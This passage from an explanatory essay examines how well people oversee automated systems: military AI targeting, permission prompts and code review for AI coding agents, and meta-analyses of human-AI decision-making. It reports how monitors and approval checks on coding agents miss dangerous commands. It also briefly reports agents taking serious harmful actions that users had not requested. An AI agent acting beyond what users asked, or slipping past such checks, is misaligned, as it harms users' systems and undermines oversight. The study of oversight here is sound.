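| Journalists report from unnamed sources | about 20 seconds per target in some cases; about 10% of names wrong | software suggested hundreds of targets |
| Review time, official figure | none public | none public |
| Share of recommendations rejected, official figure | none public | none public |

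There is also no public record of how often either system was wrong in the field. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, mentions a Pentagon investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children, but it does not link the strike to AI. A wrong target can come from an old map or a human mistake, and without records nobody outside the military can tell what caused it.

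### From approving to monitoring

The same report describes a change in American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of future wars may require complete autonomy.

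The difference affects what commanders can expect of operators. An officer who must approve each target can at least delay the attack by doing nothing. Under monitoring, the attack goes ahead unless the officer notices a problem and intervenes in time. The vigilance experiments and the record of supervised driving suggest that monitoring is the harder job.

The doctrine warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the report, adds that the doctrine tells forces to avoid excessive dependence on AI results without human control. But the doctrine also expects AI to speed up operations. Ten analysts working eight hours each can spend an hour on each of 80 recommendations, but only six minutes on each if the software produces 800.

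### What would test the militaries' reply

Asked about the new doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The fuller argument, which other armed forces also make, is that a recommendation is only a starting point: analysts compare it with other intelligence, lawyers may advise on it, and a commander decides after weighing the military value against the expected harm to civilians. Several trained people would therefore have to miss the error before a wrong recommendation led to a strike.

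The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores because they had separate records and time to read them. A targeting staff may have both. Officers also make fatal mistakes without software, so a program could save civilians even if its reviewers miss some of its errors.

But the benefit of several stages depends on whether they are independent. Suppose that a program proposes 100 wrong targets and that each of three reviewers would catch half of the errors put before them. If their failures are unrelated, the number that remains is

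100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5.

If all three reviewers look at the same file and overlook the same things, 50 remain. Later reviewers may also check less closely because they assume that the earlier ones were careful.

Records could show which case is closer to the truth. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a framework that would require some of these records, as part of its draft of the annual defence bill. According to Liang, systems would have to record target selection data and logic, and the Pentagon would keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also have the Pentagon assess whether AI erodes essential military skills, the problem that Bainbridge identified in control rooms. The House committee's version is less specific, and it was uncertain whether the Senate text would pass Congress.

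Data on the program's logic would help explain its errors. To test the claim about human judgment, an armed force would also have to record what the reviewer of each recommendation saw, when the review began and ended, which other sources the reviewer opened, and what reviewers decided at each stage and why. Rejection rates by stage would show whether later reviewers ever disagree with earlier ones. As in Dane County, investigators could not tell from agreement alone whether reviewers were deferring to the program, so they would need to re-examine a random sample of approvals and rejections using evidence the reviewers did not have.

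Such an audit would be difficult. The truth about a person or building may never be known, particularly if a strike has destroyed the evidence, and a rejected target may not be investigated further. The right answers are known in exercises, but staff who expect to be tested will probably be more careful than staff who are months into a war.

Secrecy is a weaker objection. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop in 2023 that it could not comment on reviews of particular weapons under its directive, and militaries have good reasons not to publish target files. An auditor with security clearance could still examine the files and publish only the operation's overall review times, rejection rates and error rates.

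## People who approve the actions of AI agents

Armed forces publish almost nothing about how carefully their officers check a program's recommendations, but the companies that sell AI agents to programmers have published much more about how their users check the agents' actions. A programmer might ask an agent to fix a fault in a shop's checkout page. The agent searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. It may also install a package or query a database, and it chooses each of these steps itself.

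People usually check this work at two points. Before the agent runs a command or changes a file, it can display a permission prompt, which the programmer approves or rejects. The finished work goes into a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague can review before the team merges it into the shared code. Neither check can replace the other. The prompt protects against damage during the work, such as a deleted database, which code review comes too late to prevent. Code review protects against faults in the product.

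### What the documentation expects of users

In both September 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its agent for programmers, included the sentence "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." Anthropic thereby made users responsible for the review without predicting how well they would do it. But by default the agent asked users to approve every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and those prompts made the agent safer only if users read them.

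OpenAI sells a rival agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states that everyday low-risk actions should run without friction and riskier ones should stop for review.

By November 2026, Anthropic had changed the default in Claude Code. A second AI model now, in Anthropic's words, "reviews actions instead of you", and it blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Users can still choose manual approval, and Anthropic still advises them in the documentation to review commands before approving them and verify changes to critical files.

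### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic justified making auto mode the default in Claude Code partly with data on its users. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%, and Anthropic inferred that many users were approving prompts by reflex.

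The approval rate alone cannot support that inference, because most commands are safe and a good checker should approve them. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. One programmer rejects all 5, along with 25 safe commands that seem unnecessary. Another rejects 30 at random without reading any, and catches an average of 0.15 dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of the commands, while a perfect checker would approve 99.5%.

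Other figures from Anthropic support the inference better. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, so they do refuse some requests, although a rejected plan may reflect a preference rather than an error. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts a common programming language, which is almost the same as allowing everything. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed all such commands for Python, and it lists lack of expertise and fatigue as reasons people approve commands they do not fully understand.

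Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users stop approving each step and instead monitor the agent actively, intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and the study did not count the harmful actions that nobody interrupted. These users have also moved to monitoring, which is generally harder than approving each step.

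Measuring how often people catch dangerous commands requires commands already known to be dangerous. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They caught 143 commands, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline that fits the research on complacency.

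The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Using both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. On these figures, adding a person to the automatic check makes almost no difference, although someone who saw only a few prompts a day might read them more carefully than these testers did.

The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. The study also doesn't report how often they rejected safe commands, so their wrong-override rate is unknown. And Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who adopt the automatic mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Even so, if the testers had caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would have missed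 more than half of them.

The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatic ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those in each mode may have given the agent different work.

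### The time budget for a day of prompts

According to Anthropic, developers face prompts for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. The table shows a hypothetical day with 200 such decisions.

| Type of command | Prompts | Seconds needed for each | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as running a test | 160 | 5 | 800 |
| Affects the programmer's computer, such as installing a package | 30 | 30 | 900 |
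| Affects shared or live data | 10 | 180 | 1,800 |
| All | 200 | 17.5 on average | 3,500 |

If the programmer can spare half an hour for prompts, 1,800 seconds are available, or

1,800 / 200 = 9 seconds per decision.

Nine seconds per prompt is about half of what the programmer needs on average. Someone who spends 9 seconds on every prompt spends more time than necessary on the routine commands and only a twentieth of the necessary time on the ten most dangerous ones. Running two such agents side by side would halve the time available for each prompt.

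The programmer has to read all 200 prompts to find the ten dangerous commands, and a dangerous command can look much like a routine one. Half an hour would be exactly enough to check those ten, but not all 200. Checking more carefully would help only if the programmer took time from other work. A designer can reduce the time needed by cutting the number of prompts or making each command quicker to understand.

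### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Code reviewers, the second human check, are similarly short of time. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at that company from January 2024 to April 2026.

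| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per active developer reached 2.09 times the baseline. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI, which they cautiously estimate raised an individual developer's output about 1.5-fold. The company also had more developers by then, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

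The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Reading everything with the same care would have taken each reviewer roughly three and a half times as long. But the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many as before without comment.

Like an approved prompt, an approval without comment is weak evidence, because the reviewer may have read carefully or not at all. The merge rate, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, is weak evidence too, because merging a pull request depends on the team's standard for acceptance, which had changed.

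The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. This is better evidence because it reflects what happened after merging. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging a pull request that the company had labelled as AI-written. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they warn that these measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. A faulty change is also reversed only if somebody notices the fault, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code.

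The flat reversal rate therefore fits two explanations. Automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, in which case the company lost little by reducing human review. Or the merged changes may contain faults that nobody had found by April 2026. The company could find out which is right by having experts re-examine a random sample of merged changes, or by planting known faults in test pull requests and recording which human and automated reviewers found them.

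Reviewers showed no sign of trusting AI-written code more than other code. After allowing for author, month and size, pull requests with AI-written code were as likely as others to receive a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Human review declined across the company, which suggests that the main cause was lack of time rather than misplaced trust in AI.

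This company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other firms may differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Throughout the period studied, about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI involvement had a human review. The typical rate for AI-assisted pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few people who submitted many pull requests.

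Review is much rarer in open-source projects in general. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents for popular projects had no recorded review, and that agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests made by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Projects accepted these pull requests faster and with less scrutiny from contributors who owned little of the code than from core members, who presumably knew it better. Maintainers may read a change without leaving a record, so the 61% and 79% are upper limits on the share of pull requests that went unread.

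### Automatic checks and better interfaces

Both companies now let software make most of the small decisions. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a person resumes approving actions only after the software has blocked three in a row or twenty in a session, so the person is asked only about work that has already raised suspicion. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement, in which a second agent reviews requests to go beyond the area where Codex may act freely. Software also reviews every pull request at OpenAI.

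In the invented day, an automatic check that handled the 160 routine prompts would leave the programmer 45 seconds for each of the other 40, which need 67.5 seconds on average. The ten dangerous commands alone would take the whole half hour, so the programmer would still be short of time unless the check also settled all 30 medium ones. The check also makes errors, and Anthropic fairly warned that it is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, though the experiment suggests that few users were reviewing carefully.

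A better interface might help the people who still review agents' actions. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant's chats with 159 statistics students. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors' work resembles reviewing an agent's logs after the fact, a task the researchers expect to become more common, although theirs is not software work.

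The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. In week 9 the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to read
- a way to save conversations for later
- comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a page for discussing interesting cases with other tutors
- messages to students
- one revision of the assistant based on the tutors' feedback

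The tutors most valued the filter and the discussion page. The filter made the work less monotonous, but the tutors still doubted whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues attribute these doubts to how the work was organized rather than to the interface, since the assistant changed only once in response to the tutors. A programmer who rejects a command sees the effect immediately, so this problem is probably smaller with permission prompts than with reviews of old logs.

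The tutors also gave contradictory feedback, because nobody had defined what the assistant should do. Without such a standard, nobody can calculate the share of errors that reviewers catch, and no interface can supply that standard. The study had eight participants and covered about three weeks of use. It shows what can make reviewing more bearable, which may help people stay attentive, but it did not measure whether the tutors caught more errors after the changes.

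### Legal duties

Few legal duties apply specifically to the approval of an agent's actions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Faas and colleagues note that it may apply to AI that helps grade students. The act does not list writing software itself as a high-risk purpose, so a general coding agent appears to fall outside Article 14 even if it can delete a company's live database. The act can still cover what the agent helps to build, such as a recruitment program. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions about people, so it does not cover deleted files.

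General law on contracts, negligence and data security still applies to a company that uses an agent, but the specific duty to check each command comes mainly from suppliers' documentation and employers' policies. Like the statutes, these private rules put a duty on the operator in place of requirements on the design. The AI Act's oversight rules do not appear to have required Anthropic to measure how many dangerous commands its users caught, either while it relied on their checks or before it replaced them with an automatic one.

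## What the cases share, and why operators are overestimated

In most of the cases, a design or rule relied on a person's response before anyone had realistically measured that response. For example, programmers were approving AI agents' commands well before Anthropic published a measurement of how many dangerous commands people catch.

| Case | Assumed of the operator | Test beforehand | Observed | Route to weaker rules |
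|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | pilots counter a false nose-down command within seconds | yes, but without the accompanying alarms | one of three crews landed safely | discount |
| Driver assistance | drivers watch the road and intervene in time | not required in the US | drivers braked late or not at all in 82% of 135 Autopilot crashes | discount, substitution |
| Medical software | doctors review the basis of a recommendation | not required for exempt software | in one experiment, even the most experienced radiologists left over half of wrong ratings uncorrected | exemption |
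| Risk scores | officials recognise and override wrong scores | seldom | no clear gain in Dane County; Allegheny County workers caught many data errors | substitution |
| Automated-decision laws | a person takes a real part in the decision | not required | catch rates unknown | exemption |
| Target recommendations | officers verify each target | no public results | no public error or rejection rates | exemption |
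| AI coding agents | users review commands before approving them | supplier's test published after release | testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands | substitution |

Boeing expected pilots to respond in about four seconds, and it is unusual in having given a figure. Article 22 of the GDPR does not state or imply what share of errors a human reviewer should catch, so nobody can show that its drafters got that share wrong. In such cases, overestimating operators means treating their presence as a safeguard without evidence that they perform well enough to be one.

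### Time, feedback and trust

Pilots and drivers had seconds to respond, while judges and radiologists usually have minutes, but more time did not guarantee better checking. Wrong advice misled physicians in the Pakistani trial even though they were not rushed. The hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores, but they had the original records as well as time.

Feedback differs even more. A driver who brakes too late finds out at once, but a radiologist may learn of a missed cancer only months later, if at all. A judge never finds out that a jailed person was harmless, and a loan officer never sees a refused applicant repay. People in such jobs can learn from only one of their two kinds of error, so even long experience may not teach them when to override a score.

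Operators also erred in opposite directions. They accepted too many wrong outputs in the mammogram and coding experiments, while radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight. The crew of Lion Air 610 repeatedly counteracted MCAS without working out what it was. They made neither of these errors, because MCAS gave them no advice to accept or reject.

Automation bias therefore cannot be the common cause. In each case, designers or lawmakers counted on a response they had not adequately measured.

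### Do people and AI perform better together?

The overestimation is systematic only if it runs in the same direction across many systems. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested a closely related expectation, that a person and an AI together will outperform either one alone. They combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

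They report the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| The combination compared with | Experiments | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| people alone | all | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| the better of the two alone | all | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
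| the better of the two alone | decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| the better of the two alone | creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| the better of the two alone | people better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| the better of the two alone | AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The AI helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. About 85% of the 370 measured effects came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. Results were better in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. That difference was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most human oversight consists of decisions. A programmer writing code with an agent is doing a creation task, but switches to a decision task when approving the agent's commands.

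The last two rows of the table matter most for oversight. One team in the sample used the same procedure for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they introduced four more errors per 100 reviews into the AI's answers than they removed. People who identified birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they removed 17 more errors per 100 than they introduced.

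Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong, which agrees with Bainbridge's objection to making a person check a computer that outperforms them. If they are right, an operator is most likely to improve on a machine's results when the operator was already better than the machine. An organisation that buys a machine because it outperforms its staff should not expect those staff to make it more accurate.

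Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes does not follow from the same results. Suppose that an AI's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, and that the accuracy of the operator and AI together rises from 80% to 85%. The operator used to raise the AI's accuracy and now lowers it, but people affected by the decisions are still better off than before.

The measured effects also vary widely around the average. Almost all of this variation (97.7%) reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, and much of it remains unexplained. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations, so the results are weak evidence about other ways of dividing the work. The experiments end in mid-2023 and so predate most of today's AI. They mostly measured average performance, such as accuracy. An operator who lowers it slightly could still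 be worth having if they stop rare, disastrous errors, but somebody would have to show that they do.

Vaccaro and colleagues write that most people implicitly assume a human and a machine together will outperform either alone. Their analysis shows that this assumption is wrong on average for decision tasks. It does not show how widely people hold it, because they did not survey anyone about this or compare the results with predictions by designers or regulators.

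### Ideal users and actual users

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared 60 participants with a model's predictions of how an ideal user would behave. The participants classified items as intact or defective, and a classification system gave its own verdict on each item as a red or green signal. Every participant worked with both a weak system and a strong one. The items were hard to tell apart for half of the participants and easier for the others.

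They measured how much of the outcome came from the person with the ratio

*H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*),

where *X* is the person's choice, *Y* is the system's verdict and *H* is uncertainty, measured in bits. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty about the person's choice that remains for somebody who knows the system's verdict. It is 0 for a person who always copies the system and 1 for a person whose choices are unrelated to it.

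In the table, ability is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average signals from defective and intact items. A person or system with an ability of 0 is guessing.

| Person's ability | System's ability | Ideal contribution | Actual contribution | Ideal joint ability | Actual joint ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
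| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Joint ability fell roughly 10% to 15% short of the ideal in all four conditions. The operator's contribution was furthest from the ideal when a weak operator used a strong system. These operators should have followed the system nearly all the time, but they contributed almost four times as much as an ideal user would have and did worse than the system alone. In a second experiment, 30 students in the same condition contributed 43%.

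Douer and Meyer infer that the weak operators overrated their own ability relative to the system's. Yet the participants did recognise that the strong system was better, and in both experiments their ratings of their own contribution closely tracked the measured contribution. They seem to have known roughly how much they were contributing, but not that it was too much. A designer who asked them how much they relied on the system could therefore get a fairly good answer, but would not learn from it whether the operators' contribution helped.

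In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, suggests that people interfere in this way because they want to contribute to decisions they are responsible for, and because approving every output feels wrong even when it would give the best results. It adds that people underestimate accurate systems and prefer human advice. The wish to feel useful is a plausible motive, and laws that require meaningful involvement may strengthen it, but Douer and Meyer did not test it. They measured only how much people contributed.

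### Cases chosen after failures

Much of the evidence on aviation, driving and air defence comes from investigations of fatal accidents. Selecting cases this way can make designers look biased as a group even if they aren't. Suppose 1,000 design teams estimate how well operators will respond, and half guess too high and half too low. If 10% of the systems with high guesses and 1% of those with low guesses have a serious accident, there will be 50 accidents in the first group and 5 in the second. Someone who read only the accident reports would find overestimation in 91% of them.

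The objection holds for the 737 MAX, the Uber crash in Tempe and the Patriot shootdowns. It applies less to the trials in Dane County and Sweden, or to the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, because researchers did not choose these studies after an accident. Their results are more mixed. The Swedish screening procedure did well, the risk score made no clear difference to the judge's errors, and people who were better than the AI usually improved on it.

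One reason to expect overestimation applies regardless of how the cases were chosen. A catch rate cannot exceed 100%, so a designer who assumes a nearly perfect operator has almost no room to underestimate. Similarly, real people can at best equal Douer and Meyer's ideal user. Designers and regulators who use ideal behaviour as their estimate of ordinary behaviour will therefore systematically overestimate operators, whereas those who start from an average of past measurements could err in either direction.

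The evidence thus suggests that designers and lawmakers often assume operators will catch errors without measuring how many they catch. When the implicit standard is near-perfect checking, operators' measured performance usually falls short, but this does not show that operators are generally poor. It is not known how often designers explicitly predict a catch rate, or how far off their predictions are. To find out, researchers would have to collect predictions before a system enters service and compare them with what operators then do.

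### Mistaken beliefs about operators

A weak rule can result from a mistaken belief or from an incentive. The difference matters because a designer who sincerely overrates operators has a reason to change the design after seeing how little they catch, while a company that benefits from the operator's presence may not.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes one such belief as the MABA-MABA trap. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which were traditionally used to divide work between them. Policymakers fall into the trap when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both, such as the person's understanding of context and the machine's speed and consistency. But combining them changes the work. A fast machine may leave the person no time to consider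 the context, and a person who now mostly watches the machine is doing a job that people do badly.

The meta-analysis shows that human and machine strengths do not simply add up in decision tasks. The claim that policymakers believe otherwise is an inference from the laws they write, and Crootof and colleagues say only that regulators "likely" believe it. Crootof and colleagues also identify nine purposes a person can serve in a decision. Correcting errors is only one of them, and others include giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected and slowing the process down. A lawmaker can therefore want a refused applicant to be able to speak to somebody without overestimating that person's accuracy.

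The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, covers more ground in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It lists twelve flawed assumptions in three groups:

- **Technology:** the system will stay within the conditions its designers planned for, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- **People and technology together:** automation does not influence human judgment; a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; operators have the authority to decide; combinations of people and machines work better; operators have the means to override the system; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for the system's defects.
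- **People:** operators know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions.

Several examples concern how employers organise work. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the program's choice, but they had heavy workloads and unclear guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees processed notices without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume. An experiment that tested these employees' skill without such pressures would have overestimated how many errors they caught at work.

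The EDPS illustrates every assumption with a failure, so its list cannot show how common the assumptions are or how often oversight succeeds. Some examples are also weaker than others. Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a program's risk ratings, which the EDPS takes as a sign of automation bias, but the Dane County trial showed that frequent agreement alone does not prove deference. The EDPS also says that 737 MAX pilots came to distrust MCAS, although Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

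Even tests that measure operators can mislead designers if they are unrealistic. Boeing's simulator test without the alarms is a documented case. Results can also be too optimistic when participants are still alert. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' catch rate fell by about two-thirds over a long session, so a test of only the first few prompts would have greatly overestimated it. Tests can also underestimate operators, because participants with nothing at stake may check less carefully than they would at work. The evidence doesn't establish how many approvals rest on unrealistic tests.

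Hindsight may help such beliefs survive accidents. Once investigators know which signal mattered, they can easily think that a competent person would have noticed it. Crootof and colleagues recall the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. An instrument showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core, yet the accident at first looked like the operators' fault because they had uncovered the core. Boeing, too, initially blamed the pilots. If everyone treats each accident as one person's lapse, no accident gives them a reason to lower their estimate of operators in general. This explanation for overestimation in these cases is conjecture. Testing it would require people to judge the same operator's situation with and without knowing how it ended.

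### Liability and the moral crumple zone

A company can have reasons to keep an operator regardless of how well it thinks the operator performs. One is that an operator with little real control can take the blame for a failure and so protect the machine's makers. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on technology and society, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Crootof and colleagues extend the idea to legal liability. As long as the law holds the person at the controls responsible, a designer has an incentive to keep a person there, whether or not that person can prevent a failure.

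They cite the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering without noticing. The Navy charged him with homicide and then committed almost half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the system to its destroyers. When the article appeared, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology was known to have faced consequences.

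Surveys suggest that the public assigns blame in a similar way. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), 250 people each read one of five versions of a crash. In every version, a car that had been driving itself for a long time suddenly asked the driver to take over, and the driver failed to do so. On a 100-point scale, participants held the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but did not blame the driver less for it. They also put about as much blame on drivers whose minds had wandered as on those who had chosen to use the entertainment system.

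*Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports a different result from three studies with 628 participants, covering driving, medicine and military decisions. People blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. The two results may be compatible. The driver in the study discussed above had a duty to supervise the car and take over, so participants could have seen the failure to do so as a broken norm. If so, a manufacturer whose terms of use require constant attention helps determine who gets blamed. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because participants put most of the blame even on the driver who had been paying full attention.

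It is well established that people often blame operators for failures they had little power to prevent. It is mostly conjecture that designers keep operators in place to absorb this blame. Crootof and colleagues offer one piece of indirect evidence from a program that diagnoses patients without a doctor. Its developer carries malpractice insurance because no doctor can take the liability. Having an operator also does not reliably protect companies. A Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal crash, and Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion after prosecutors charged it with fraud over the 737 MAX.

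### Compliance costs and political appeal

The evidence is stronger for the incentive to avoid regulation, because it is visible in laws such as Article 22 and the American exemption for medical software. Crootof and colleagues add that American agencies can involve a person in a decision to make it harder to challenge in court. Teachers in Texas successfully challenged an algorithm that affected their jobs on the grounds that they could not find out how it had reached its conclusions. Such procedural claims are harder to win if an official took part in the decision.

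Some organisations have responded to these incentives. When Duke University developed Sepsis Watch, which warns hospital staff of a dangerous reaction to infection, the team worked with regulators to ensure it counted as decision support, not a diagnostic device. Current FDA guidance treats a sepsis alarm as a device, so regulators can close such a route. In New York City, some employers told job seekers that they did not rely solely on automated tools. These examples show that organisations notice the thresholds, but not that they would otherwise have left people out of the process.

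Companies often remove the human operator when the law does not reward them for keeping one. In the first quarter of 2020, YouTube took down more than 6.1 million videos, about 94% of them after automated flagging. American law did not require people to make those decisions, and using people would have been prohibitively expensive. Whether cost favours human oversight therefore depends on whether adding a person is cheaper than meeting the requirements that the person's presence removes.

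Politicians and officials have another reason to favour a named decision-maker. Crootof and colleagues observe that people are tempting targets for regulation partly because they are easy to identify. A rule that an official must approve every decision is short and easy to explain, while a limit on a program's error rate requires technical argument about how to measure errors. This explanation fits the Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop, but nobody has tested it against lawmakers' actual reasons.

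Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop". They call its misuse "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because it makes a system sound safe without any explanation of what the person does. The phrase makes sense for a remotely controlled robot, whose sensors send information to a controller that sends commands back. But in everyday use, keeping someone in the loop only means giving them information. A company can therefore use the phrase to suggest that a person has control when they only receive information.

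Wilson and colleagues go further and argue that deployed decision systems contain no such loop. That claim is too broad for AI agents, which act, observe the result and sometimes wait for a person's permission before acting again. The paper makes its argument without new data, so it does not show that the phrase misleads buyers or lawmakers. But it usefully recommends asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is of that effect.

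A Michigan case shows why those questions matter even when human review helps. The state's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and seize their tax refunds and wages, with no employee involved. An audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those an employee had reviewed. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud. If the two groups of cases were comparable, the reviewers prevented many false accusations, so the promise was reasonable. But the state could still describe a process as human-reviewed even if, as before, more than four in ten of its accusations were wrong.

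## Design and oversight rules based on measured performance

Michigan promised that an employee would take part in every finding of fraud, but not that employees would catch any particular share of the false findings. A rule could require both. American regulators of railroads, nuclear plants and medical devices come closest to this, because they require companies to design machines around their users and, in some cases, to test machines and users together.

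### Railroads, reactors and medical devices

| | What the company must show | For which users | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic train control | the system is safe, with human limits taken into account | the intended operators and maintainers | Federal Railroad Administration |
| Nuclear control rooms | the design reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles" | control-room crews | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
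| Certain medical devices | the design and labels allow effective use | the intended users | FDA |

Positive train control stops a train automatically to prevent certain accidents, such as running through a switch in the wrong position. A railroad argues in a safety plan that its system does this reliably. The Federal Railroad Administration reviews the plan, and acknowledges in its guidance (2020) that compliance with such performance-based rules can be "highly subjective".

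The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 236*, still in force in August 2026, sets more concrete rules for the operator's display and controls. Designers must consider operators' education, abilities and working environment. According to Crootof and colleagues, the design must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give adequate warning before the operator has to act, and explain the system's automatic actions. Urgent information must appear in the centre of the operator's view, and a display may use no more than seven colours.

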